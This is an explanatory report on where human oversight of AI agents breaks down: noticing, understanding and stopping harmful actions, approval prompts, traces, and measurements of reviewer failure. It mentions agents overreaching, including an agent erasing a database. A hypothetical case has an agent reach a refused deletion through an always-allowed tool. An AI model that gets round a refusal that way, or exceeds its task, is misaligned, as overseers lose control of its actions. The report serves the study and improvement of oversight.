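# Where human oversight of AI agents fails: noticing, understanding and stopping a harmful action

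## What does overseeing an AI agent involve, and what are its stages?

Human oversight of AI agents is the work people do to keep them from causing harm. People limit what an agent may do, approve or refuse its actions, watch it run, and check what it has produced. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on files, programs, accounts or websites. If a user asks for help clearing a full disk, a chatbot can suggest a command for the user to run, whereas an agent looks through the folders, picks what to delete and runs the command itself. Companies offer agents for writing software (such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot), compiling research reports and operating a web browser.

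An AI agent's mistakes can be hard to undo because it takes actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mentions cases ranging from deleted files on one person's machine to an agent from the company Replit that erased a database. The usual safeguard is a reviewer, which here means anyone who approves, watches or checks the agent's work. But reviewers let through a lot of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. In one experiment, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the overreach. The right remedy depends largely on whether they failed to see those actions, misread them or saw no good way to stop them.

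The AI model only partly determines what a reviewer can see and stop. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe an agent system as a combination of a model, the software "harness" around it, the environment it acts in, and the user or institution that gives it authority. The harness determines which actions the model can take, which credentials it holds, where a person must give approval, and what the system records. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore be very different to oversee.

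The approval prompt is the most familiar of these controls. It holds an agent's action, typically running a command, changing a file or reaching an outside service, until a person allows or refuses it. Answering it takes more judgment than answering a phone's request to let an app use the camera, which is the same every time. A coding agent puts its commands together as the task unfolds, so the reviewer, as Salerno and colleagues point out, has to judge both what the command would do and whether it fits the agent's assigned task.

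Reviewers also get a trace, the record of an agent's steps. According to Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, current traces contain the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, references, and screenshots if the agent uses a browser. The system they studied, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, puts most of the known controls in one window. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, watch the browser live, take over the mouse, approve any action that cannot be undone, and read a summary with the final answer. The user has to find the problem before any of these controls can help, and a trace detailed enough to contain every error soon becomes too long to read.

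### Before, during and after the run

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run, whereas most writing on oversight describes how it should work. They let the developers define oversight for themselves, and identified four forms of oversight work from the interviews.

Some oversight happens before the agent has a task. Developers choose how much the agent may do without asking, write standing instructions in a project file, and keep lists of forbidden actions; one developer kept adding to a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control. Developers put very different amounts of effort into it. One regarded the instruction file as the most important asset in the setup, while another had left the default settings alone. Several felt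 they had little control over how the agent worked, whatever they configured.

The next stage is co-planning, in which the developer and agent draft a plan together. The developer corrects the plan and sometimes writes the crucial lines of code, and they divide the job into pieces small enough to test one at a time. Developers do this largely to reduce later review and repair. It is hard to know how much detail to include. Experienced programmers take security and performance requirements for granted, but an agent may overlook them if the plan omits them.

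The developers rarely watched the agent live. Most never set out to read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that joint planning partly explains this, because the resulting small tasks finish quickly and leave little to watch.

The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. They read through the changed lines, ran tests, or had another AI model judge the result. Their thoroughness depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was laborious because the developers hadn't written the code themselves, so they understood it less well and read it more slowly. They also felt obliged to go over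 everything again each time the agent fixed something, in case it had changed other parts.

To cope, they took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and they skimmed. When the subject was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such habits as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. That description seems fair, but interviews cannot measure how many faults get past each shortcut.

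Approval prompts combine these forms of oversight, because settings made beforehand determine which actions need approval and a reviewer responds while the agent is working. Longer tasks strain approval prompts more than the other forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action in a long and complex chain. It recommends that they instead make decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible the actions are, alongside live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

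The sample was narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the participants handed over fairly small tasks. But a year later, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found much the same range of oversight. People set constraints in advance, followed the agent's run, or reviewed the result, and they adjusted their scrutiny to trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

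### From cue to action

Besides knowing when a reviewer steps in, we need to know what has to go right for that person to catch a harmful action. A prompt during the run and a review after it can fail for the same reason, and two prompts can fail for different reasons. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that helps identify these conditions. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, and it covers many kinds of AI systems, from hiring software to insulin pumps.

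The framework divides oversight into monitoring (checking the system against some standard) and intervening (acting when monitoring reveals a risk). Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection. The overseer looks for cues, which are evidence that something is wrong, and accumulates them until they warrant action. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an observer can tell signal from noise and how much evidence the observer demands before responding. A reviewer who refused every request would block every harmful action but also make the agent useless, so a high number of refusals doesn't show that a reviewer can tell harmful actions from safe ones.

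In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available to the overseer and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening has two preconditions. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination. The intervention must also be feasible at that moment, given the effort, cost and time it takes.

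For an agent's reviewer, these five conditions come down to one precondition and three stages:

- Availability is the precondition that the cue is within the reviewer's reach, on the screen or by a check they can run.
- Perception is the stage at which the reviewer looks in the right place, or runs the right check, and takes in the cue.
- Interpretation is the stage at which the reviewer works out what the cue means and judges whether it calls for action.
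- Intervention is the stage at which the reviewer refuses, stops, corrects or reverses the action, and it works.

Some failures could be assigned to more than one stage. A cue on page 30 of a log that the reviewer could have opened counts as available, so a reviewer who never opens the log fails at perception. If checking would take an hour but the decision is due within a minute, the cue can hardly be called available, which is why Gaube and colleagues include timeliness in availability. They also list a correct grasp of the situation under the ability to act, although it comes from monitoring. It fits better under interpretation, since otherwise a single misunderstanding would count as two failures. Willingness belongs with intervention, because a reviewer who knows that an action is harmful but allows it because a deadline is an hour away has interpreted the action correctly.

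The reviewer stops a harmful action only if the case gets through all four stages, counting availability as a stage here. A stage's pass rate is the share of cases reaching it that get through. If every pass rate were 90%, the reviewer would stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the harmful actions, or about 66%. If the pass rate for perception alone fell to 30%, the reviewer would stop about 22%, and perfecting the other three stages would raise that only to 30%.

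This division is older than AI agents. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which draws heavily on research on pilots, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Interpretation, as defined above, covers the last two, because a reviewer needs to foresee a command's result as well as understand the command. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens distinguished four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) to ask how far a machine should take over each. The same stages can also help locate where a person supervising a machine goes wrong.

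Article 14 of the EU's AI Act follows a similar outline. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies (availability and perception), interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (interpretation), and disregard, override or reverse the output or halt the system (intervention). The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments that took effect in July 2026 extended the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

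### One deletion, four failures

A hypothetical case shows why it helps to separate the stages. A developer tells an agent to free disk space on a nearly full server. One of the largest folders holds the only backup of a customer database. The agent requests permission to run a command that would delete the folder, the developer fails to prevent it, and the backup is lost.

Perhaps the developer was answering from her phone, where the prompt read "Run cleanup.sh?" above two buttons and the app gave her no way to open the script or look into the folder. Here availability failed, and more care on her part would not have helped. Whoever designed the prompt could fix this by having it show which folders the command will delete and whether other copies exist. The source of that information matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is a real safeguard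 only if that person can see into the loop independently. If the developer has only the agent's remark that the folder contains old files, she has nothing to check it against.

If she is at her desk instead, she has the whole command on the screen. It lists fourteen folders, the eleventh of which is "backups/customers", and at the bottom is a warning that no other copy exists. This is her thirtieth prompt of the afternoon, and nearly all the earlier ones were requests to list files. She reads the first two folder names and clicks "Allow". The screen showed everything she needed, so the failure is one of perception. Showing more details, which was the remedy for the phone, would make the warning harder to find. She needs fewer prompts about harmless steps and a layout that puts the irreversible part at the top. The developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they skim, or that they read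 the plan instead of the work, run the same risk.

A more careful developer might read every word of the prompt and still misunderstand it. Suppose it is June and the prompt includes the line "Last remote copy: 3 March. Copies kept 30 days." She takes this to mean that a copy is safe in remote storage and allows the deletion, though the storage service discarded that copy in April. At this stage, it would help if the prompt stated that no backup will exist after the command runs, or if someone who knew the storage rules also checked it. Larger type would not help, because she had already seen the line. The developer who shipped code in an unfamiliar language was exposed to the same kind of failure. That developer had looked at every line, but after a month with the language may not have been able to tell a sound line from a faulty one.

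Finally, suppose she fully understands the command and clicks "Refuse". The disk is still full and the agent still has its task, so it turns to a general clean-up tool, which she had marked "always allow" that morning, and the tool empties the same folder. Her intervention fails even though her judgement was right. It could also have failed because she lacked the authority to hold up the job, or because she hit the stop button when the deletion was half done. A refusal that ruled out the outcome as well as the one command would have helped, as would a system that moved deleted files to a holding area from which she could restore them. Better information or training would not have solved the problem. Based on their interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues recommend something close to this: permission systems should distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach,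 make clear what can be reversed, and stop treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had experienced a milder form of the problem. Correcting an agent mid-run worked so unreliably that one of them would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Someone investigating the loss would learn little from the server's records. They would show the same request, the same click on "Allow" and the same empty folder for the developer on her phone, the one who skimmed and the one who misread the date.

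## How can anyone tell at which stage a reviewer failed?

Rates computed from records of clicks, such as approval rates, cannot show at which stage a reviewer failed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the reviewer allows 970. The 30 refusals may include all the harmful requests or none of them, and the approval rate is 97% either way. Override rates in clinical software, which measure how often doctors dismiss an alert and go ahead with the order, have the same weakness. A rate of 90% is alarming if most alerts are right but sensible if nine in ten are irrelevant.

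Counting only the harmful requests helps, provided somebody knows which ones they were. A reviewer who allowed 15 of 20 harmful requests stopped 25% of them, but that figure combines noticing, understanding and stopping. To find the weak stage, an investigator has to count how many cases reached each one.

### The chain formula

Let *a*, *p*, *i* and *v* be the pass rates for availability, perception, interpretation and intervention. The chance *C* of catching a fault is then

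*C* = *a* × *p* × *i* × *v*

Each rate is measured only among reviewers who passed the previous stage, so the formula holds even if the stages influence one another. The result can be wrong if the rates come from different groups, for example if someone multiplies the share of ordinary reviewers who notice a warning by the share of experts who understand it in a quiz.

Review fails at availability for a fraction 1 − *a* of all faults, at perception for *a*(1 − *p*), at interpretation for *ap*(1 − *i*) and at intervention for *api*(1 − *v*). Dividing each fraction by 1 − *C*, where *C* is the catch rate, gives that stage's share of the failures. The benefit of repairing a stage is calculated differently. Perfecting a stage with pass rate *r* would raise the catch rate from *C* to *C*/*r* if the other rates stayed the same.

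A stage's share of failures can be a poor guide to that benefit, because more cases reach the early stages and can fail there. Suppose again that perception has a pass rate of 30% and the other stages 90%. Availability then accounts for about 13% of the failures and interpretation for about 3%, but perfecting either would raise the catch rate by 2.4 percentage points.

In an eye-tracking experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists searched CT scans for 157 lung nodules, small spots that can be a sign of cancer, while researchers recorded which nodules came close to the centre of each person's gaze. The table gives the figures for the radiologists with the lowest and highest rates of recognising what they had looked at.

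| | Lowest recognition | Highest recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules near the gaze | 100 of 157 (64%) | 124 of 157 (79%) |
| Nodules reported, of those near the gaze | 47 of 100 (47%) | 103 of 124 (83%) |
| Missed without looking | 57 | 33 |
| Missed after looking | 53 | 21 |
| Expected finds with perfect search | about 74 | about 130 |
| Expected finds with perfect recognition | 100 | 124 |

The radiologist with the lowest recognition missed slightly more nodules by not looking at them than by failing to recognise them. Even so, this radiologist would have found 53 more nodules with perfect recognition and only about 27 more with perfect search, because they would probably have failed to recognise many of the extra nodules they looked at. The radiologist with the highest recognition had more to gain from a better search.

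The estimate of 27 extra finds assumes that the radiologist would also have recognised 47% of the unseen nodules, which may be too high. If the radiologist tended to look at conspicuous nodules, the unseen ones were fainter, and at a recognition rate of 20% a perfect search would have added only about 11 finds. The calculated gain is an upper estimate whenever the cases that newly reach the later stages are harder than those that reached them before. Similarly, an agent's reviewers may overlook the most obscurely worded warnings, which they would also be least likely to understand. If they overlook a plain warning because it is at the bottom of a long list, the estimate need not be too high.

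### Measuring the stages

When someone seeds faults, meaning puts them in on purpose, investigators know how many of them a reviewer could have caught. Airports already do this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe the Threat Image Projection system, which many countries require. It adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of travellers' bags, and screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take more training. Such a score measures noticing, understanding and stopping together, and only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to seed.

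An investigator can check the availability stage without the reviewer, by looking for the cue using the same screen and tools. Checking the other stages requires some evidence of what the reviewer did or knew.

Eye tracking can show whether the developer in the earlier example ever looked at the eleventh folder in the list. If she didn't, she failed at perception. But she may have looked at it and taken nothing in, so researchers often use gaze length as a rough sign of how far a person processed what they saw. Reading time is easier to collect, because software can log how long a prompt was open or whether the reviewer opened a file. If the prompt was open for two seconds, she can't have read fourteen folder names carefully, but even two minutes would prove little, since she could have been answering an email.

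Timing can also suggest the wrong explanation. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among L shapes, and added trials that always contained a T. The students then found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials and took longer to answer that there was no T, on average 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. These results suggested a more thorough search, but in a later experiment with eye tracking and two kinds of target, the added trials did not increase the number of items that people inspected. They drew people's gaze towards items that resembled the targets.

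Another method is to freeze the task and ask what the person knows at that moment. In Endsley and Rodgers (1997), *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, 20 air traffic controllers watched replays of real errors, and the researchers asked them at two points what they knew about the traffic. An experimenter could blank the developer's screen just before she clicks, then ask which folders the command will delete, to test perception, and whether a copy will survive, to test interpretation. But people who expect questions are likely to read more carefully, and a wrong answer may mean that they saw the cue and forgot it.

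Comprehension questions asked after the decision can't influence it. They are especially useful for distinguishing a failure to understand the action from a failure to stop it. If the developer has clicked "Allow" and can explain that the command destroys the only backup, she probably understood the danger and went ahead for some other reason. But she might have worked it out only when asked, so an open question such as "What will this command do?" should come before any question that mentions the backup.

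Experimenters can also tell the reviewer that a fault exists and let her look again. If she now finds it, she was able to see the cue and understand it. The first time, she either looked too briefly or saw something odd and didn't think it worth an objection. If she still finds nothing, the experimenter can point to the faulty line. If she then considers it harmless, her difficulty is in interpreting it. Radiologists have long known that many small abnormalities missing from chest X-ray reports are visible once someone points them out. But finding a fault after a warning is weak evidence of how often a reviewer would find it in ordinary work.

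Finally, a reviewer can be right by luck, for example by objecting to a faulty line because its formatting looks odd. Asking the reviewer to repair the line can reveal this, since a repair that removes the fault is good evidence of understanding. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may understand the fault but lack the skill to fix it, which is a failure at the intervention stage.

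No single method covers every stage, so counting the failures at each stage requires several methods applied to the same cases. The next section describes one such count, from a study of silent defects, which are faults in finished work that the standard checks do not reveal.

### Ability and readiness to object

All these counts concern faults, but reviewers also stop things that are fine. Signal detection theory takes both into account. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of safe actions that the reviewer stops. From these it computes two numbers:

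*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is about −1.65. The reviewer's sensitivity, *d*′, is their ability to tell harmful actions from safe ones. The criterion, *c*, is higher when the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting.

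A lenient reviewer might stop 50% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. Sensitivity is then 0 − (−1.65), or 1.65, and the criterion is 0.82. A strict reviewer might stop 80% of harmful actions and 21% of safe ones. Sensitivity is then 0.84 − (−0.81), also 1.65, and the criterion is about −0.02. Both reviewers distinguish harmful actions from safe ones equally well, but the strict one objects more readily. If 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful, the lenient reviewer stops 10 harmful actions and 49 safe ones, while the strict reviewer stops 16 harmful actions and 206 safe ones.

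An organisation that looked only at hit rates might send the lenient reviewer for training, even though telling them to refuse more often would produce the same result. Whether stopping six more harmful actions is worth refusing 157 more safe requests depends on how serious the harm is and how much delay matters. To catch more harmful actions without more false alarms, the organisation has to raise the reviewer's sensitivity, for example through clearer evidence or more expertise.

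A reviewer's criterion, or readiness to object, can reflect either interpretation or perception. Interpretation is the stage at which the reviewer judges whether a cue calls for action, and Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions among the influences on it. But a reviewer who stops looking early, which is a failure of perception, will also tend to object less often to harmful and safe actions alike. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading model of visual search with separate thresholds for how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target and how long they search before answering that there is none. Hit and false-alarm rates can separate ability from readiness, but separating these two thresholds takes something like eye tracking.

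### Rare faults and the danger of seeding too many

A reviewer's readiness to object depends heavily on how often there is something to object to. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search simulated baggage for tools among other everyday objects. When the share of bags containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the share of tools that people missed rose fourfold. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters for oversight because nearly all of an agent's actions may be harmless.

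Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition where targets appeared on 1–30% of trials and one where they appeared on 40–60%. People needed much stronger evidence to report a target when targets were rare. This criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity hardly changed. Novices and professionals did not differ reliably. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

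Eye movements suggest that part of this shift happens before people judge any particular cue. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses of rare targets to people answering without ever inspecting the target. A search that ended too soon can therefore appear as caution in the statistics.

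The effect also occurs in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer would remain about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice and 12% in the session. The images were the same, so the gap can't be due to their difficulty.

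A test with many seeded faults is therefore likely to make reviewers look better than they are. If one in five approval prompts in an experiment is dangerous, participants will soon expect danger and look for it. Reviewers who see one dangerous prompt in a thousand will probably catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

Seeding can have this effect on natural faults too. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, targets appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a target raised the overall share to 25%, and people then caught more of the targets in the ordinary trials. Seeding can therefore help keep reviewers alert, but it distorts any measurement of how alert they were without it. The improvement was greatest for targets similar to the added ones. A company that seeded only file deletions could make its reviewers better at spotting deletions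 but no better at noticing leaked passwords.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because this feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. They suggest that such experiments overstate the effect for workplaces with little or no immediate feedback. A reviewer who never learns the results of the agent actions they allowed may therefore be less affected than a laboratory participant, although the study by Evans and colleagues shows that the effect can be serious outside the laboratory.

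The safest course is to seed faults rarely and vary them, but this is slow. At one seeded fault per 100 requests, collecting 50 faults takes 5,000 requests. Even then, with a catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Splitting the misses among the stages leaves even fewer cases for each.

### What went wrong for pilots and radiologists

Two classic studies of the stage at which people fail reached different results. In 1996 Debra Jones and Mica Endsley classified errors in aviation incident reports by the three levels of situation awareness in Endsley's theory. About 76% were errors of perception, 20% of comprehension and 3% of projection. The most common cause, at about 35% of all errors, was failure to attend to available information.

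In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded radiologists' eye movements as they looked for nodules on chest X-rays, and used the recordings to classify the nodules they missed. A miss was a search error if the radiologist never looked near the nodule, a recognition error if their gaze passed over it only briefly, and a decision error if their gaze stayed there longer but they still didn't report it. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at or near most of the nodules they missed.

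Some of the difference comes from definitions. Under this report's definitions, a brief look without recognition could be a failure of either perception or interpretation, so interpretation accounts for 45% to 70% of the radiologists' misses, depending on how those looks are classified. Endsley's perception level is broader than the perception stage used here. It includes cases where the information was unavailable, which cannot happen with a nodule visible on the film, and cases where people perceived the information and then forgot it.

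An eye tracker records where a radiologist looked, but someone reading an incident report has to infer what a pilot knew from an account given afterwards. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, show how uncertain that inference is. Two experts applied Endsley's levels to 200 reports from a German system for anaesthesia incidents. They agreed on whether there was an error of situation awareness in 90% of cases, but on its level in only 67%. Cohen's kappa for the level, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.48.

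A case from Schulz and colleagues shows why experts might disagree about the stage. A nurse prepared a syringe with clear fluid and told the anaesthetist that the remifentanil, a strong painkiller, was ready. The syringe held no drug, and the ampoule was lying next to it. The anaesthetist connected the syringe, and the patient's pulse and blood pressure rose. The researchers classed this as a comprehension error because the anaesthetist had assumed the syringe was ready for use. But they wrote that the visible ampoule was "not perceived or not integrated", so the anaesthetist may have failed to notice it or failed to understand what it meant.

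They attributed 38% of the 200 cases to perception, 31.5% to comprehension and 12% to projection, and found no error of situation awareness in the rest. When a case involved several related errors, they counted only the most basic one, which favours perception. For example, if staff had not connected a monitor and then failed to realise that the patient was short of oxygen, the case counted as a perception error. Even so, comprehension and projection, which both belong to interpretation as defined here, together account for 43.5% of cases. Whether perception or interpretation accounts for more cases therefore depends on where one draws the line between them.

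Regrouping the levels does not change their order in aviation, where perception would still account for about three quarters of the errors. Anaesthesia and aviation also differ, although both studies used incident reports and the same three levels, so method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Different raters could account for part of the gap. Pilots and controllers have to keep up with many changing sources of information, and may plausibly miss more than a radiologist looking at a single image. None of these collections of failures can give a pass rate, because they leave out the cases in which people got everything right.

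Search errors made up a larger share of the radiologists' misses when there was more material to search. They accounted for only about 30% of the misses on the chest X-rays. In the CT experiment, the two radiologists in the table never looked near 52% and 61% of the nodules they missed. A CT scan of the lungs is a long stack of images, and on average the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung tissue in a little over three minutes. Reviewing one short prompt is more like reading a single X-ray, while reviewing a trace of several hundred steps is more like reading a CT scan.

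## Where do people fail when they check an agent's finished work?

People who miss a fault in an agent's finished code have usually checked the code, but in ways that could not have revealed the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found this in *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment with 36 people and a coding agent that sometimes gave them faulty work. They recorded each person's actions in enough detail to count the failures at each stage.

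The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described asking an agent for a feature, trying a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Several had realised they were being careless only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. The experiment therefore compared obvious faults with faults that were hard to notice.

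The participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks, such as totalling the charges on members' accounts. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent about it. Before submitting a task, they had to run and pass a set of hidden checks. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

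The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants did one task of each type in each of two rounds, and between the rounds the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done.

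The software logged every message to the agent, every edit and test run, and every time participants went back to the task description. Smart glasses filmed what participants saw and tracked their gaze, and a watch recorded heart and breathing data. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work and how confident they were that the result met all the requirements.

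In the billing task, the code was supposed to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds. A participant could find the mistake by reading the code or by testing it with one charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

### Where the 71 cases ended

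One participant did nothing on the last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. In 65 of them (92%), the participant did something beyond the required check. The table shows how far participants got in each case.

| Outcome | Cases | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 | Perception |
| Made only generic extra checks | 23 | Perception |
| Tested a risk unrelated to the defect | 5 | Perception |
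| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 5 | Interpretation |
| Recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 | Intervention |
| Repaired the defect after a relevant check | 26 | None |
| Repaired the defect by another route | 2 | None |

Generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its solution, took no account of the particular task. In 40 cases participants made a targeted check of something that the requirements made risky, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and repaired it in 26. They also repaired two defects without a targeted check, at least one of them by reading the code.

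Participants repaired 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant never had evidence that revealed the defect. In 5 (12%), the participant had the evidence but misread it, and in 4 (9%), the participant attempted a repair that didn't work.

The chain formula turns these counts into pass rates. Availability was 100%, since everyone had the code on the screen and could run it on any input. If the two defects repaired by another route count as having passed every stage, then

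*C* = 1 × 37/71 × 32/37 × 28/32 = 28/71

The pass rates are about 52% for perception, 86% for interpretation and 88% for intervention. Perfect perception would have raised the catch rate from 39% to 76%, compared with 46% for perfect interpretation and 45% for perfect intervention.

As with the radiologists, the estimated gain from perfect perception is probably too high, because the people who never produced revealing evidence may also have been worse at understanding it. But perfect interpretation or perfect intervention would each have added only about four fixes. If these participants had seen the evidence and then fixed just five of their 34 defects, perception would still have been the most valuable stage to improve.

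In the second round, participants made extra checks about as often as in the first, but they repaired 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They produced revealing evidence in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and misread it once instead of four times. After allowing for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found a reliable improvement in recognising and repairing defects, but not in producing the evidence. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of the improvement. One participant who had failed a task in the first round decided there might be "a trap in the questions".

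### Did they fail to look or fail to understand?

The result depends on counting all 34 early failures as failures of perception, because perception includes running the right check and these participants did not run it. But to choose the right check in the billing task, a participant had to realise that the code should treat refunds and cancellations differently, which takes understanding as well as attention.

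In the five cases where participants tested an unrelated risk, they had evidently thought about what could go wrong but picked the wrong risk. Moving these cases to interpretation gives 29 failures of perception, 10 of interpretation and 4 of intervention. A person who reruns the supplied example and stops has arguably also misjudged what a pass proves. One participant described doing this: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". If the 23 cases of generic checking move too, interpretation accounts for 33 of the 43 failures and perception for 6.

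Some participants may also have read the faulty line without seeing anything wrong with it. In one task the agent had written "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than", so the code merged classes that were merely back to back. Someone who read that comparison and accepted it saw the cue and failed to interpret it, but would probably appear in the table under generic checks. Dissanayake and colleagues report overall gaze measures, such as how many times per minute the eyes came to rest, which cannot show whether a participant looked at a particular line.

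There is good evidence that programmers can examine a faulty line of code and still accept it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. Each assertion was a line of code stating what must be true of a short function's result. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They had a single statement to examine and knew it might be wrong, so most of these errors were probably failures of interpretation. The 86% pass rate for interpretation in the coding experiment may look high because it covers only people who had already devised a check that would reveal the fault, and because a wrong total on the screen is easier to recognise than a wrong line of code.

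Most of the 34 cases still seem to be failures of perception. Reviewers can only interpret a cue they have taken in, and a participant who never tested a refund had no wrong total to interpret. But this differs from skimming past a warning, and telling these participants to look harder might only have produced more generic checks. They needed to know which requirements the existing checks had left untested. One participant noticed, unaided, that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, then tested this and found that the code failed.

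Software testers had a similar weakness long before AI agents. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that testers tend to run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure, and attributes this to confirmation bias. Testers who believe the code works look where it does work, so a mistaken judgement can cause them to miss a fault.

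Other participants left the choice of test to the agent. One copied in the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Agents are unreliable at checking work too. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports on ten agents that worked through a command line. They tried to verify nearly every solution they completed, but on average their checks exposed only 61% of the incorrect ones, and they repaired only 49% of the errors exposed. Multiplying these averages suggests that self-checking corrected roughly 30% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, so a reviewer has good reason to act on an agent's warning but much less reason to assume a solution is correct because the agent found no error.

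### Confidence, time and experience

Participants seldom suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. These are not necessarily the same 34 failures that came before any revealing evidence. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for defects that participants repaired and 4.12 for those they did not. In the second round, it was 4.22 and 3.94, even though participants had by then seen their earlier results.

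Kaufman and Murali found that programmers were similarly confident, at about 4 out of 5, whether the assertion was correct or not. Some assertions came with a plain-English explanation. These explanations did not improve the programmers' judgement overall, and poor ones raised average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 without an explanation.

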